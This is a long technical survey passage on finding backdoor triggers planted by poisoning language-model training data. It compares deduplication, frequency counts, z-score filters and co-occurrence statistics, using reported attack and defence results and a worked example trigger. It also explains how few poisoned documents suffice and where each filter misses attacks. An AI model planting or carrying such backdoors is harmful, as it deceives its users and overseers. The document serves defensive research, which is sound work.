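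The first method removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and the second removed 3.04% of the documents. On a collection of news articles, the figures were 19.4% and 13.63%. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs. Most groups of near-duplicates were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933. Many of the near-duplicates were machine-made pages that differed only in details, such as the cities and dates in an advertisement for flights.

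How much duplication is found depends heavily on the method. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that an initial comparison of whole web documents marked about 0.7% of them as near-duplicates. This comparison wrongly matched long documents, so a search for shared passages replaced it for those, and it found that 21.67% of the text was duplicated.

Deduplication would stop someone who posted the same page 250 times, because it would remove all but one copy, but it would not remove a short trigger from documents that otherwise differ. If two 1,000-token documents share only a five-token phrase, they have one five-token sequence in common out of 1,991, a similarity of 0.0005. The phrase is also far shorter than the 50-token minimum.

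Deduplication helps a detector mainly by removing innocent repetition, such as long licences and copied articles. Any phrase that is still frequent must occur in texts that differ from one another. Slogans, product names and short footers remain too, because they are under 50 tokens, like the planted phrase. The defender should count phrases after deduplication, because the model will learn from the deduplicated text.

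### Finding repeated phrases, then testing them on the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for counting, in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. They argue that a model learns a backdoor by memorising something that many training texts share, whether a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. A successful attack must therefore leave a repeated element in the data, so a list of all the repeated elements will include the trigger.

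Their mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds. They consider a model chosen from d possible models and trained on N poisoned texts. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new texts containing the trigger is less than its error rate on the poisoned training texts plus

√((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

This term shrinks as N grows, so more repetition guarantees a more reliable backdoor. But an upper limit on the error can't show that an attack with few repetitions will fail. The limit is also far too loose to apply to real networks. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights has an ln d of about 2.2 billion, so the limit is uninformative until there are more than a billion poisoned texts.

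Wang and colleagues poisoned SST-2, a set of 6,920 short film reviews, and trained BERT on it. The attack success rate was below 50% with 25 or fewer poisoned reviews, but reached 89% with about 59 (0.85% of the set). These numbers of poisoned examples are similar to those for other simple backdoors in fine-tuning.

The Bad Memorization Cleanser defence first trains a model on the suspect data and lists every element found in more than 0.5% of the texts. It then inserts each listed element into texts that lack it and checks the model's answers. If at least 85% of the answers switch to the same label, the defence treats the element as a trigger and deletes every text that contains it. Finally, it trains a new model on the remaining texts.

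| Dataset | Distinct words | Words above the 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 15,104 | 368 |
| HSOL (offensive language) | 16,917 | 302 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 167,389 | 842 |

Only one of the 368 words in the first row was the trigger, so counting alone would have been wrong more than 99% of the time. But it cut the number of words to test by a factor of 41.

Together, the two steps cut the average attack success rate from 93.4% to 11.2% across the three datasets and four kinds of attack, while accuracy on clean texts fell by less than one percentage point. The method found the trigger in all ten runs of every combination. It raised false alarms in just one, where it flagged three slurs along with the planted word "tq". Those slurs nearly always occur in texts labelled offensive, so the model had learned to react to them as it would to a trigger.

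The tests were easy in one respect, because the rare trigger appeared in 10% of the reviews in the main SST-2 experiment, 20 times the threshold. Unsurprisingly, the results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 1%.

The 0.5% threshold is also unsuitable for pretraining. On SST-2, it is 35 reviews. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, it would be about 775,000 documents of average poisoned length, roughly 3,000 times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues call 0.85% an extremely low rate for a working attack, but that is true only because their datasets are small. If the defender lowered the threshold to 250 documents, the list would grow from a few hundred words to tens of millions of phrases.

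The second step is also harder to scale, because a defender can check both labels of a review classifier but can't check every way a chatbot might misbehave. Wang and colleagues ran one test on a chatbot, Alpaca 7B, with a backdoor that made it write negatively whenever a certain politician's name came up. Their method cut the attack success rate from 44.5% to zero, but 1% of the training data was poisoned. The method also trains the model twice, which took eight minutes in total for BERT and would be extremely expensive for a large pretrained model.

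### Word frequencies in instruction data

When each text comes with an answer, the first step can be more selective. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, rank words by how much more frequent they are with one answer than with the others. For film reviews, the score of a word for the positive label is

ln(its share of all words in positive reviews / its share of all words in negative reviews)

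The method first discards very common words such as "and" and "are". It also sets a minimum for the negative count, so that a word that occurs only once, in a positive review, doesn't get an infinite score from division by zero. The published scores imply that the method treats all negative counts from zero to three alike. The defender then inserts the 100 or so top-scoring words into negative reviews and checks whether the model changes its answer.

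Raghuram and colleagues tested this on FLAN-T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters. They added "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2 (181 reviews) and left the labels unchanged.

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Score | Attack success rate when inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3% |
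| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47.0% |

The review columns give the number of occurrences. The trigger ranked first, but only narrowly, because words of praise are naturally much more common in positive reviews. The insertion test separated the trigger from these words more clearly, but inserting "powerful" still changed more than half of the answers, since the word is a good reason to call a review positive.

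Longer triggers make the insertion test more work. A model trained with the trigger "tell me seriously" gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time when given the whole phrase but only 21% when given "seriously" alone, so testing single words would miss it. Raghuram and colleagues suggest trying pairs and triples of the top-ranked words. But 100 words make 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples, and "me" might not be among them because it is common enough to be discarded. They also suggest counting two- and three-word sequences from the start, which would take less work.

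The ranking does much worse when the attacker can change labels. Adding "Seriously" to 17 negative reviews and relabelling them positive produced an attack success rate above 95%. The word already occurred in ordinary negative reviews, so 17 more positive ones hardly affected its score, and it ranked 639th. With twice as many poisoned reviews it ranked 149th, so a defender who tested the top 100 words would have missed the backdoor both times.

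## Testing whether a phrase predicts a label

The ranking that Raghuram and colleagues used takes little account of how many texts contain a word. "Powerful", which occurred 36 times, scored almost as high as the planted "seriously", which occurred 196 times. The z-score, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing a word's imbalance across labels with what chance would produce in that number of texts.

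### The z-score

Suppose n training texts contain a word, and a share p of them have a particular label. If the word had nothing to do with the label, p should be close to p₀, the label's share of the whole training set. The z-score is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The denominator is the standard deviation of p expected from chance alone. A z-score of 3 therefore means the share is three standard deviations higher than expected, which happens by chance about once in 740 tries.

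If two labels are equally common and a trigger always comes with one of them, p₀ is 1/2 and p is 1. The numerator is then 1/2 and the denominator is 1/(2√n), so z = √n. A perfectly predictive word scores 3.2 if 10 texts contain it and 15.8 if 250 do. No word found in n texts can score higher than √n, so a word must appear in at least 10 texts to score above 3.

With balanced labels, the formula becomes the difference between the number of texts with the label and the number without it, divided by √n. For Raghuram and colleagues' counts, the result is about 12.4 for "seriously" and 6.0 for "powerful", a much wider gap than in their ranking.

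### Filtering four datasets

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the z-score to remove poisoned texts before training. They treated a backdoor as a spurious correlation, a shortcut that a model learns in place of the real task. Such shortcuts also arise without an attacker. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "nobody" and "never" are so common in the contradictory pairs that models learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears.

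The four datasets were a version of SST-2 with 67,349 texts from film reviews, OLID (11,916 posts labelled offensive or not offensive), AG News (108,000 news items on four topics) and QNLI (100,000 question-sentence pairs). He et al. poisoned 20% of each training set and gave the poisoned texts a single target label. One attack inserted rare strings such as "cf", another inserted a fixed sentence, and a third rewrote each text to fit an unusual grammatical pattern.

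Their filter calculates a z-score for every word. A second version does the same for syntax paths, which run from the top of a sentence's grammatical structure down to one word's part of speech. Both versions look for outliers about 18 standard deviations or more from the average z-score. (These standard deviations measure the spread of all the scores, so the threshold is not the same as a z-score of 18.) The filter then discards every text that has both the suspicious feature and the label that feature predicts. Unlike most rival methods in the study, it needs neither a trained model nor a clean dataset.

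The table gives the results for words. The first figure in each cell is the false rejection rate, the share of clean texts that the filter discarded. The second is the false acceptance rate, the share of poisoned texts that it missed.

| Dataset | Rare strings | Inserted sentence | Rewritten grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 24.6% / 0.0% | 26.5% / 1.2% |
| OLID | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.9% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
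| AG News | 3.6% / 0.0% | 5.5% / 0.0% | 12.1% / 25.9% |
| QNLI | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 0.5% |

The filter worked perfectly against rare strings on three datasets and almost perfectly on the fourth. It also found all the poisoned texts when the trigger was an inserted sentence, but it discarded almost a quarter of the clean texts in SST-2. This is probably because the sentence inserted there was "I watched this movie", whose words are common in film reviews. The filter discarded a much smaller share of clean texts in the other datasets, where the trigger was a short proverb.

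Triggers made by rewriting a text's grammar have no fixed word, but the word filter still caught most of the poisoned texts, presumably because the grammatical pattern makes certain function words more common. The exception was AG News, where filtering by syntax paths and then by words reduced the share of poisoned texts missed from 25.9% to 7.2% but raised the share of clean texts lost from 12.1% to 32.1%.

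He et al. then trained BERT on the data left by this combined filter. When the triggers were rare strings, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to within 0.2 percentage points of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data. When the trigger was rewritten grammar, the rate on AG News fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%, although the filter had removed nearly 93% of the poisoned examples.

### How much poison the filter leaves

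The AG News result is less surprising given the number of poisoned texts left in the training set. The attack had poisoned 21,600 texts, so a miss rate of 7.2% left about 1,550, far more than many backdoors need.

He and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, using the grammar attack and the word filter. Multiplying their miss rates by the size of each attack gives the number of poisoned texts left:

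| Dataset | Share poisoned | Poisoned texts missed | Roughly how many | Attack success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1% | 17.1% | 115 | 38.2% |
| SST-2 | 5% | 0.7% | 24 | 20.8% |
| SST-2 | 10% | 0.5% | 34 | 23.9% |
| SST-2 | 20% | 1.2% | 162 | 37.3% |
| QNLI | 1% | 0.4% | 4 | 4.4% |
| QNLI | 5% | 0.7% | 35 | 5.3% |
| QNLI | 10% | 0.5% | 50 | 7.2% |
| QNLI | 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 19.6% |

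A classifier trained on clean data makes the mistake the attacker wants on 16.9% of the rewritten SST-2 texts and 3.9% of the QNLI ones, so those are the lowest rates a filter can be expected to reach. On SST-2, the attack that poisoned 1% of the data did more damage after filtering than the one that poisoned 5%, because more of its poisoned texts got through. The published error rates at 5% and 10% poisoning are identical for the two datasets, which looks like a copying mistake.

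The filter also discarded the most clean texts per poisoned text removed in the 1% attacks. In SST-2, it discarded 18.7% of the clean texts to remove a few hundred poisoned ones, and in QNLI, it discarded 20.6% to remove about a thousand.

The damage from leftover poison also depends on the model. After the combined filter was applied to QNLI, the 20% grammar attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT but 60.3% of the time on RoBERTa, a similar model with better training. A defender who tests the filtered data on one model can't assume it is safe for another.

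### Triggers that are ordinary words

In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the insertion attack with medium-frequency and common triggers, again at 20% poisoning. Before filtering, every attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. After filtering, the success rates for rare, medium-frequency and common triggers were 9.3%, 6.2% and 9.2% on SST-2, and 4.8%, 7.6% and 5.2% on QNLI. The published table has its accuracy and success columns swapped. The appendix doesn't give how many clean texts the filter removed, which could be many for a common trigger.

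With so many poisoned reviews, frequency makes little difference. Li and colleagues' fitted line for BERT allows a harder test, because it gives the smallest number of poisoned reviews that should make a word of a given frequency work as a trigger. If half of the clean reviews containing the word are positive, the z-score is the number of poisoned reviews divided by the square root of the total number of reviews containing the word, clean and poisoned.

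| Clean reviews with the word | Minimum poisoned reviews | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 65 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 73 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 156 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 984 | 9.4 |

The score is lowest, at 4.6, for medium-frequency words, which fits Li and colleagues' view that these are the hardest triggers to defend against. That is still well above what chance would normally produce for one word.

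None of these attacks would reach He and colleagues' cutoff of 18 standard deviations. If no word had a real link to any label, the z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, and real links only widen the spread. A word therefore needs a z-score of at least about 18 to reach the cutoff. With two balanced labels, a word that appears only in texts with the attacker's label must appear in 18², or 324, of them to score that high, so a trigger planted in 250 texts would fall short. By comparison, a word found in every poisoned text of the 20% attack on SST-2, and nowhere else, would score around 100.

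### Competition from genuine words

Lowering the cutoff also flags words that predict the label for legitimate reasons. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) uses the same z-score in an attack that leaves the labels correct. It also proposes a defence, DeBITE, which deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training texts. With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, DeBITE lowered the BITE attack's success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%. The rate fell from 49.9% to 33.9% for an attack that rewrites grammar, and from 31.5% to 27.9% for one based on biblical writing style. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, presumably because many of the deleted words were useful.

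When a small attack changes labels, its trigger is also hard to distinguish from ordinary words that predict a label. In Raghuram and colleagues' attack with 17 relabelled reviews, the trigger "seriously" has a z-score of only about 1.8. Doubling the number of poisoned reviews raises the score to 3.9, still well below the 6.0 for the ordinary word "powerful".

Genuine words outrank a trigger more easily as the dataset grows. A genuine word appears in more texts, so its z-score rises with the square root of the dataset's size. The trigger's score does not rise if the number of poisoned texts needed stays roughly constant, as Souly and colleagues found. In ten times as many reviews, "powerful" would score about 19 if it kept the same label share, while a trigger planted in 250 reviews would score at most 15.8. In a million reviews, "powerful" would score about 72. It would surely appear in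 some negative reviews, which would lower its score, but many words of praise would still outrank the trigger.

For large datasets, it would be better to rank words by the lower confidence bound on their label share. If all 250 texts containing a word have the same label, the true share is at least 98.8% at the 95% confidence level. Few words of praise are likely to have a share that high across a million reviews, so a rare trigger would rank higher. This doesn't help with common triggers, because their clean occurrences keep the share close to normal.

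In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) use a word's influence on a classifier instead of its label share. They train a small, temporary classifier on a balanced part of the suspect data. For each text with the label under test, they delete one word at a time and record how far the classifier's score for that label falls. A word's influence is the average fall over all the texts containing it. They then discard every text with that label that contains a word above a chosen percentile of influence.

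Afane and colleagues designed SCOUT for triggers that fit the subject of the text, such as "fever" in medical texts where the payload is a diagnosis related to high blood pressure. They report that it detects such triggers and preserves accuracy, while adding 19% to 32% to the time of one fine-tuning run. But a percentile cutoff always flags some words, even in clean data. High influence also doesn't show that a classifier is wrong to rely on a word, since "terrific" should strongly influence any good classifier of film reviews.

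The same problem appears in work on models whose training data is unavailable. *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranks single tokens by how strongly they push a film-review classifier towards each label. For a poisoned classifier with a 100% attack success rate, tokens such as "Effective", "infectious" and "idiot" dominated the ranking, which would have led a defender to the wrong target label. The proposed remedy is to exclude tokens typical of each label, but it is unclear how many to exclude.

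### Testing phrases as well as words

A filter that scores pairs of words can miss a trigger that a single-word filter finds easily. When He and colleagues scored two-word sequences instead of single words on SST-2, attacks using an inserted sentence still succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but attacks using rare strings succeeded 100% of the time and those using rewritten grammar 94.8%. A string inserted at random positions has different neighbours in each text, so each pair it forms occurs too seldom to get a high score.

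Single-word tests have the opposite weakness with phrases made of common words, so a defender should test several lengths separately and keep the candidates from all of them. But running more tests produces more false alarms. Testing a million phrases against two balanced labels would produce up to about 2,700 z-scores above 3 by chance, but fewer than one above 5 on average. At a cutoff of 5, nearly all the false alarms would be phrases with a genuine link to a label.

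### From labels to judged behaviours

The responses in a chatbot's fine-tuning data usually have no labels, so *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* describes filtering by label correlation as limited to text classification. But a defender can create labels by judging the responses. Raghuram and colleagues point out that many responses fall into categories, such as answering or refusing a request.

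*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* tested attacks whose payload was either an abusive reply or an unjustified refusal. To measure the attacks' success, GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the payload. A defender could use a similar judge to label every response in a training set, then calculate each phrase's z-score for "refused" or "abusive".

Other recent filters examine each training example without looking for a link between a phrase and a label, and they have done poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three datasets, one of them about refusals. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality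 of each example. Most configurations found no poison, and the best missed more than half.

A rare behaviour makes a trigger easier to detect. When every example with the trigger shows the behaviour, the z-score is √(n(1 − p₀)/p₀). Suppose 2% of all responses are refusals (p₀ = 0.02). A trigger in 50 examples that all end in refusal then scores 49.5, compared with 7.1 if the labels were balanced. But a phrase that occurs only once, in a refused request, scores 7. The z-score is unreliable for such small counts, so the defender should set a minimum count, such as the 20 examples suggested earlier for fine-tuning data, or calculate the exact probability.

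A phrase's score also depends on which examples the defender compares it with. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. If 90% of all responses comply, a trigger that appears in 50 examples, all compliant, scores only 2.4. If the defender looks only at harmful requests, and 10% of those responses comply, the same trigger scores 21. The defender therefore has to identify which requests are harmful as well as which responses comply.

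Random mistakes by the judge do little harm. In the refusal example, if the judge missed a fifth of the trigger's refusals, the trigger's score would fall from 49.5 to about 39. Mistakes that depend on the wording do more harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) identifies refusals in safety-training data by matching a list of typical phrases, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that a similar list, which included "can't", slightly overestimated refusals because ordinary answers contain the same words. One of its examples is a question about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". If the training data had many questions about that song, its title might look like a trigger for refusal.

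Genuine links between phrases and labels remain a problem here. Words about weapons or hacking should predict refusal in any carefully trained chatbot, just as "terrific" predicts a positive review. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested candidate tokens directly on backdoored models and found that innocent phrases can also suppress refusals. In one refusal test on Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only 345th by strength of effect. None of these works reports z-scores for judged behaviours, so the number of false alarms on real instruction data is unknown.

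Judging responses also requires a list of behaviours to look for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, avoid this by searching for repetition in the responses, such as the rude sentence that ends all their poisoned translations. A small reference model first answers each request. The method marks an example as suspicious if any sentence in the training response shares too few word pairs with the reference model's answer. It then groups the suspicious responses by the words they contain. Poisoned responses form tight groups because they share the payload, so the method keeps the most scattered group and discards the rest.

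In the main tests, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, this method found 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with essentially no false alarms. In another test, with rare-word triggers in 1% of 10,000 translation examples, it found only 65.4% of the poisoned examples, which would leave about 35 in the data. The reference model is essential at low poisoning rates. When 1% of the data was poisoned, grouping alone wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of the clean examples. On datasets with no poison, the full method still discarded 0.04% to 9.4% of the examples.

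Chen and colleagues criticise He and colleagues' z-score for requiring a lot of computation. That may be fair for syntax paths, which require parsing every sentence, but the word version only needs counting. The two approaches could also work together, with a tight group of responses serving as the label and the z-score then identifying the words in the requests that predict it. The main obstacle is open-ended requests, which have a wider range of good answers than translation does. Two good poems about eggs may share almost no word pairs, so the reference model would mark nearly every response as suspicious.

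*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model instead. The method asks both models the same questions and looks for sequences of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. A sequence counts as evidence of poisoning if it appears in at least 60% of the responses to one kind of task. In the paper's attacks, the task itself activates the behaviour, so the requests contain no planted phrase that a z-score could detect.

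## Testing for co-occurrence in unlabelled pretraining text

Web pages have no labels or requests, so a defender searching a pretraining corpus has to discover both the trigger and the payload. If the two repeatedly appear in the same documents, the defender can link them by counting how often they occur together. Linguists have for decades used association measures to find idioms and technical terms, and the same formulas work for any two phrases.

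Suppose the prankster's poems all open with the line "hark, the kettle sings". In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 contain "marmalade tugboat", all of them poisoned, and 1,000 contain the opening line. Those 1,000 are the 250 poisoned documents and 750 ordinary pages that quote the line.

### The two-by-two table

The measures all first sort the documents by which of the two phrases they contain. The figures in brackets are the counts expected if the phrases were unrelated.

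| | With the opening line | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "marmalade tugboat" | 250 (0.00025) | 0 (about 250) | 250 |
| Without "marmalade tugboat" | 750 (about 1,000) | 999,999,000 (about 999,998,750) | 999,999,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

One document in a million contains the opening line, so 250 unrelated documents should contain it 0.00025 times on average. In general, if n of N documents contain one phrase and m contain another, unrelated phrase, the expected number containing both is E = n × m / N. The observed number is k.

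### Scoring a pair

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the simplest measure. It compares the observed overlap with the expected one on a logarithmic scale:

PMI = log₂(k / E)

In the example, the overlap is a million times the expected number, which gives a PMI of 19.9 bits. But PMI doesn't measure how much evidence there is. If two phrases occur only once, in the same document, their expected overlap is a billionth of a document and their PMI is 29.9 bits, so every such pair would rank above the trigger. A page with 500 five-word sequences found nowhere else (a plausible number for a long page) has 124,750 of these pairs.

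A z-score, which worked well for labels, is no better here. It relies on the bell curve, which approximates a count well only when the expected count is about five or more. Two unrelated phrases with the frequencies in the example would appear together once in about one corpus in 4,000. The z-score puts that single co-occurrence 63 standard deviations above the average, as if it were impossible. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) gives a similar case. When a word's expected count is 0.01, the true chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%, but the bell curve puts that chance at about 3 in 10²³.

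Dunning recommended the log-likelihood ratio instead. It compares two explanations of the table. In one, the opening line is equally likely in documents with and without the trigger, and in the other the two probabilities differ. The score, G², measures how much better the second explanation fits:

G² = 2 × the sum over the four cells of O × ln(O / E)

Here O is a cell's observed count and E its expected count, and an empty cell adds nothing. For the example,

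G² = 2 × (250 ln 1,000,000 + 750 ln 0.75 + 250) ≈ 6,976

The final 250 comes from the cell for documents with neither phrase. Moore points out in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* that G² equals 2N times the mutual information between the two phrases. It therefore grows in proportion to the size of the corpus when the shares stay the same.

Fisher's exact test gives a probability with no approximation. It keeps the totals in the table fixed, scatters the trigger's documents at random, and adds up the chances of every overlap at least as large as the observed one:

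p = the sum, for j from k to the smaller of n and m, of C(m, j) × C(N − m, n − j) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The overlap in the example can't exceed 250, so the sum has one term, and p is about 10⁻¹⁵¹⁵.

Fisher's test is the safer choice for rare phrases. On half a million pairs of matching English and French sentences, Moore found that probabilities estimated from G² understated, up to eightfold at the stricter cutoffs, the number of word pairs expected by chance. Fisher's test took only ten minutes longer, 67 instead of 57.

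### Correcting for a trillion tests

A million possible triggers and a million possible payload phrases make 10¹² pairs. If the defender tested each pair at the usual 5% level, as many as 50 billion unrelated pairs could pass. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then passes only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to a G² of about 57. With that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm among 10¹² unrelated pairs is at most 5%.

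The threshold grows slowly with the number of pairs. Testing 100 million phrases against 100 million others gives 10¹⁶ pairs, but the threshold rises only to about 75. The trigger in the example scores nearly a hundred times that, so it is still detectable with that many tests.

Moore gives a real case where the correction matters. If an English word and a French word each occur only once, the probability that they fall in the same sentence pair by chance is 1 in 500,000, which looks very significant. But the English text had 17,379 such words and the French text had 22,512, making about 391 million possible pairs. About 782 of those pairs should occur together by chance, and 19,312 actually did. Roughly 4% of the observed pairs were therefore coincidences, which is about 20,000 times the probability for a single pair.

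Moore's method works for any measure and any cutoff. The defender calculates how many pairs should reach the cutoff by chance, then divides that number by how many actually do. Unlike a Bonferroni threshold, the result estimates what fraction of the list of pairs reaching the cutoff is noise. In a web corpus, though, that fraction would be close to zero at a G² cutoff of 57, because the list would be full of phrases whose words belong together.

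### Why innocent pairs also pass

The next table gives scores for several pairs in a corpus of a billion documents. Its last row is based on the Apache licence passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

| Pair | Documents with each phrase | Shared documents | PMI | G² | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and payload | 250 and 1,000 | 250 | 19.9 | 6,976 | 10⁻¹⁵¹⁵ |
| Two hapaxes on one page | 1 and 1 | 1 | 29.9 | 43 | 10⁻⁹ |
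| Two phrases in the same three documents | 3 and 3 | 3 | 28.3 | 124 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Two phrases that share a few documents | 250 and 250 | 3 | 15.6 | 59 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Two lines of one licence | 45,000 and 45,000 | 45,000 | 14.4 | 991,000 | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Only the hapaxes fail the corrected test. Two rare phrases pass if three websites copied the same paragraph, and even two phrases that each appear in 250 documents pass if they co-occur three times. The test correctly rules out chance in these cases, but people reuse text for many reasons, so a pass doesn't single out a trigger. Ranking by G² wouldn't put the trigger at the top either, because the licence scores about 140 times as high.

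As with z-scores, a larger corpus makes the ranking worse. If the corpus and the number of copies of the licence both grow tenfold, the licence's score also grows tenfold, while the score of a trigger planted in 250 documents stays near 7,000.

*Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures* tested how well the measures pick out true collocations, such as idioms and legal terms. Evert and Krenn ranked word pairs from German texts by each measure and had people mark the collocations. For adjective-noun pairs, 65% of the 100 ranked highest by G² were collocations, compared with 51% when ranked by frequency alone and 23% for mutual information. But for the rarer combinations of a preposition, a noun and a verb that they tested, no measure was significantly better than picking at random.

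Evert and Krenn's task was different from a defender's, since the idioms a linguist wants to find would be false alarms in a search for triggers. Their results still suggest that statistics on a few occurrences can't show which associations matter.

Hapaxes, words that occur only once in a corpus, are the easiest to deal with. Weeber, Baayen and Vos, in *Extracting the Lowest-Frequency Words*, searched medical abstracts for words that appear unusually often near the term "side effect". The probability that a hapax falls near that term by chance equals the share of the corpus near the term. Every hapax near the term therefore passes a test at the 5% level if that share is below 5%, and none passes if it is above 5%. Because the test can't separate relevant hapaxes from irrelevant ones, Weeber and colleagues concluded that hapaxes should be left out from the start.

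Leaving out rare items had a drawback for them, because 68% of the words their medical expert had marked as relevant occurred fewer than five times. A defender looking for triggers can leave out rare phrases more safely, because the attacker has to repeat the trigger. The cutoff can therefore be far above one, such as the 50 documents suggested earlier for pretraining. The defender can also require the two phrases to share at least 50 documents, since each poisoned document links the trigger to the payload. This second requirement removes the middle rows of the table but keeps the licence.

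### Language is not random

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, makes a broader objection to these tests. People choose words for a purpose, so the hypothesis that two phrases are unrelated is never exactly true, and a large enough corpus will always show that it is false. Kilgarriff gives the example of cat food and shoe polish, which seem unrelated but which people may both buy more often on Saturdays or in cold weather. A thousand shopping trips wouldn't reveal such a weak link, but a billion probably would.

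Kilgarriff tested whether words occur independently by randomly splitting 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves, so that the halves differed only by chance. If words were independent, a measure of each word's difference between the halves would have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group, which included "chandelier". Many common words differed enough to fail a test of whether the halves came from the same source.

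The problem is therefore much smaller for rare words, including planted triggers. It matters more when the payload is a common phrase, because the payload and a trigger candidate may then both appear slightly more often in some topic or kind of website. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, traces the randomness in corpus counts to the selection of the texts, which suggests treating whole documents or websites as the sampling units. Koplenig (2019) goes further and argues that corpus linguists should give up significance tests, because a collection of texts is not a proper sample of a language. That argument has less force here because a defender with the full training corpus isn't trying to generalise to English, and can use G² to rank candidates without trusting the probability attached to it.

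Kilgarriff's own remedy is to compare relative frequencies when there is plenty of data. Every document containing "marmalade tugboat" also contains the opening line, compared with one in a million other documents. A defender could flag only phrases for which this share is close to 100%. This would exclude loosely related phrases, but it would still flag many harmless names. For example, pages that mention the small town of Punxsutawney nearly always mention Pennsylvania.

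### Base rates

According to earlier estimates, about 90 million five-word sequences occur at least 250 times in a trillion words of web text. If we round this to 100 million candidates and assume that one is a trigger, a test that always catches the trigger and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent phrases would still leave about 100,000 phrases to inspect, only one of which is the trigger. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

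The test would need a false alarm rate of one in a million to cut the list to 100 phrases. A language model could screen the phrases before people look at them, but if it kept 1% of those that aren't triggers, 1,000 would remain.

Filters that remove a fixed share of the data have a related problem, because they remove examples even when none are poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a poison filter for captioned images that was tested on data with no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples when the data came from one source and 20% when it came from several. Web text comes from millions of sources, and removing even 5% of a corpus of a billion documents would discard 50 million clean ones.

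*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* set three of its detectors to flag 2% of the data, which matched the actual share of poison. A defender wouldn't normally know that share, and the detectors still performed poorly. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the poison was 0.00016% of the text.

The defender could also delete the flagged documents without inspecting them. If the 100,000 flagged phrases occurred in 250 documents each, this would remove at most 2.5% of a billion-document corpus. Another option is to keep 50 documents for each flagged phrase and delete the rest. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, so this might stop a similar one without anyone identifying it. The model would learn less about new products and obscure names, and some complex or very large models might still learn the backdoor from 50 examples.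 Nobody appears to have tested such a cap.

Acting on phrases also helps a defender find almost every poisoned document. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that a filter needs this near-perfect recall because so few documents are enough for a backdoor. Its main attack used about 500,000 documents. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave 5,000, and with only 2,500 the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger when the model had 32 attempts at each. A filter that judges documents one by one will nearly always miss some, but once a defender has identified a fixed trigger phrase, a search finds every document that contains it.

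### Payloads with no fixed wording

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the payload was random gibberish that differed in each poisoned document. No payload phrase recurred, so there was nothing to put in the second column of the table. The prankster's poems would cause the same problem if each opened differently.

The defender can replace the payload phrase with a property of the text. For gibberish, a suitable property is how surprising a language model finds the next 50 tokens. Suppose the defender marks the most surprising 1% of all passages. If all 250 appearances of a trigger come just before a marked passage, then

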